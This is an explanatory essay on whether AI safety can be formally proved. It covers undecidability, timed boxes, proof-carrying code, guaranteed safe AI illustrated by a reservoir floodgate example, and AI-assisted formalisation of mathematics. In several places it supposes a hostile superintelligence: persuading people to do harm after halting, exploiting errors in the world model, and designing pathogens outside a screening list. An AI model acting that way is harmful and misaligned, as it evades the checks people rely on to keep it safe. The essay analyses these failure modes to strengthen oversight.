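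There are also individual programs that are harmless but that nobody can prove harmless from a given set of axioms. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and does harm only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but Kurt Gödel showed that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Gödel's result to argue that a checker with fixed axioms will always miss some safe systems. This is true, but engineers have little reason to build the systems that such a checker would miss.

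So the theorem is correct, but the paper's title doesn't follow from it. No checker can correctly judge every program, but there might still be a proof that a particular superintelligence is safe. CSER doesn't claim that anyone will find one, and warns that a complex program can have unintended consequences even when they are predictable in principle. Language models are far from the kind of program CSER has in mind, because nobody chose their parameters to be easy to check.

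### A box with a timer

Suppose a box stops every program after one hour. A checker can then decide whether the program that Alfonseca and colleagues constructed will do harm. The checker runs *T* in isolation for an hour and sees whether it finishes. If *T* doesn't finish, the harmful part never starts. Contrary is no longer a threat either, because the timer would stop it before the checker finished examining it.

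The impossibility proof doesn't apply to the timed box, but the box isn't safe. If *T* finishes in one second, the program can do harm in the rest of the hour. It could also spend the hour writing a message that persuades somebody to do the harm after the program has stopped. Melo and colleagues, who recommend building AI systems that always halt, accept that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is safe but doesn't guarantee that it is.

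Testing every input is infeasible in practice, even for inputs of about 37 characters, because there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as it is produced and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This takes much less computation because it checks only the outputs that occur, but someone must first write a program that recognises unacceptable outputs.

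The timer also has to cover the whole system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues noted in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that developers already stop a language model after a fixed number of steps, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may run forever. They suggest a single counter for all the calls.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that a certificate for one finite system does not extend to the systems it might become. The paper proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no general method can determine whether a system's next change will preserve its safety. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. That goes too far, for the reason CSER gave in 2021. A system that switches every night between two verified programs never stops changing but stays safe. Developers could also build a system to reject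 any change that doesn't come with a new proof, which would preserve its guarantee but exclude some good improvements.

### Only running what has a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to make proof a condition for running powerful AI. Hardware would run only software that carries a proof that it meets requirements set by people. AI systems could discover the algorithms and write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. They argue that a system "can't do what's provably impossible", however intelligent it is.

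As with an oracle's theorems, people could accept such a proof from a system they don't trust, because the program that checks it can be very simple. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes about 300 lines of code.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AGI. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile superintelligence may well find it. But a property that nobody has proved may still have a proof, perhaps one too long for anyone to write down, in which case the system is safe but nobody can show it. The argument gives people a good reason to distrust unproved systems when their adversary is much better than they are at finding flaws, but no reason to expect that they can get the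 proofs.

### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of such a guarantee. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

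Suppose a superintelligent system operates the floodgates of a reservoir behind a dam 50 metres high.

- **World model.** Rain raises the water by *r* metres a day, where *r* is between 0 and 3. The gates lower it by *u* metres a day, where *u* can be at most 4. If the level today is *h*, the level tomorrow is *h* + *r* − *u*.
- **Specification.** The level never exceeds 50 metres.
- **Verifier.** Each day the system proposes a value of *u*. The verifier accepts it only if the water would stay within the limit in the heaviest rain, so that *h* + 3 − *u* ≤ 50, or *u* ≥ *h* − 47.

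At a level of 49 metres, the verifier accepts any release of 2 metres or more. At 50 metres it requires at least 3, which the gates can release. So if the level is within the limit today, it will be within the limit tomorrow, and by the same reasoning on every later day. If the system proposes nothing acceptable, a simple backup program releases 3 metres, or whatever is left.

This short proof covers an unlimited number of days, which no amount of testing could. The verifier doesn't examine the system's internals, so the system could be a neural network that nobody understands. The system's goals don't matter either, because even a system whose goal was to flood the valley could only choose among releases that, according to the model, keep the water behind the dam.

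### Is the model true?

The proof covers only the model, but the safety of people downstream depends on the actual dam. If a storm adds 5 metres to a full reservoir in a day, the dam overflows even with the gates fully open, though the proof contains no mistake. The model also implicitly assumes that rain falls evenly through the day. If the level is 49 metres and 3 metres arrive in the first hour, the water reaches nearly 52 metres before a planned release of 2 metres can lower it much.

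Most real-world systems are more complicated than a reservoir. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules, and that even with such rules people could rarely measure the starting conditions well enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool, argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality.

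Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers. The guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system that someone has proved safe for *n* steps will really be safe with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If the reservoir model has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong on any day, it can guarantee only a 69% chance of a safe year. To guarantee a 99.9% chance, the daily chance of error must be no more than about one in 365,000. Thirty years of records in which the model was never wrong would support a limit of only about one in 3,700. Treating the model's errors as random is also risky when a superintelligence chooses the actions, because it might look for cases where the model is wrong.

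They also point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a hydrologist can read "at most 3 metres a day" and object that it rained harder in 1953, whereas test results rarely show what the testers assumed.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that an AI system would have to predict the world accurately to carry out a complicated plan against humanity, so if such systems are possible, accurate models must be too. But the system would need good predictions only for the plan it chose, while a verifier's model has to cover every plan it might choose.

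Their most useful practical suggestion may be to keep checking the model while the system runs. If a gauge shows the water rising faster than the model allows, the backup program takes over. They also suggest limiting guarantees to a fixed period, after which the system stops unless someone has verified it again. These measures work if the error is detected before it causes damage, as it probably would be in a reservoir that fills over several days.

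### Does the specification say enough?

The specification does not stop the system from emptying the reservoir and leaving a town without water. The engineers could add a minimum water level and a limit on how fast the water may rise downstream, because they know roughly what can go wrong with a dam. It is much harder to write down what a general assistant must never do. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute may stop working once a powerful system optimises for it. They suggest using AI to criticise proposed specifications and to find cases where two specifications conflict.

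For DNA synthesis, the choice of specification affects both how hard safety is to prove and how much the proof guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes a proof that a piece of DNA is safe for humans as "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't yet know what much of our own genetic material does. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more modest goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This goal largely avoids the objection, since comparing an order with a fixed list requires far less biology. But the guarantee is much weaker, because a superintelligence might design something dangerous that isn't on the list.

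### Can anyone verify a neural network?

Even a small language model has a few billion numbers, which *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues is far too many for today's verification tools. Proofs also often treat these numbers as exact, although computers round them, and the talk argues that this makes the conclusions irrelevant.

These are strong objections to proving something about the network itself, but the reservoir's verifier avoids them by checking only what the network proposes. Tegmark and Omohundro prefer to replace networks with ordinary code once the networks have learned something useful. In a toy example from *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of the approach, an automated method analysed a network that had learned to add and wrote a program that did the same. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.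 The example doesn't settle the critic's doubt that explicit software will match machine learning at the things machine learning does best, because addition is not one of them.

Proofs about software also depend on the machine that runs it. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, so Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about chips and tamper detectors as well.

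### The falling cost of proof

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, had taken people "gargantuan effort", and they counted on AI to make such work routine. This has largely happened in mathematics. Mathematicians used to spend years on formalisation, which means rewriting a proof so that a computer can check every step. A team led by Georges Gonthier took six years, until 2012, to formalise a single theorem with a proof of about 250 pages.

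That theorem is one part of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced in October that the company, Axiom Math, had formalised all of it in Lean in 24 days. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code. That is about 625 pages of the original proof a day, whereas Gonthier's team averaged about 40 a year. This compares only time and leaves out the cost of running the agents.

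The work also improved the mathematics. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published one, and many smaller mistakes. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes using an alternative route for that theorem. Nine days later, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced the formalisation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes another project that people had expected to take years.

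All this makes the verifier's job much easier, but it helps less with the specification, even in mathematics. According to the Xena blog, the statement that Axiom proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and by mid-November the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. In about 38 of OpenAI's 290 papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's new skill at proving theorems but warn that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

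Xena considers the existence of the proof to be by far the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct. This makes sense for a complete list of groups, because a mistake in one definition would probably leave a gap in the list, making the theorem false and unprovable. Safety specifications don't have this protection. If an engineer forgets to require a minimum water level, the specification becomes weaker and easier to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence that the engineer remembered everything.

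Making proofs easier to produce doesn't improve the world model either. Axiom's agents worked from definitions and a proof that mathematicians had already written, and they never had to measure anything. The reservoir's engineers could probably use the same agents to verify their gate software in an afternoon, but they would still need to know how heavy the rainfall could be.
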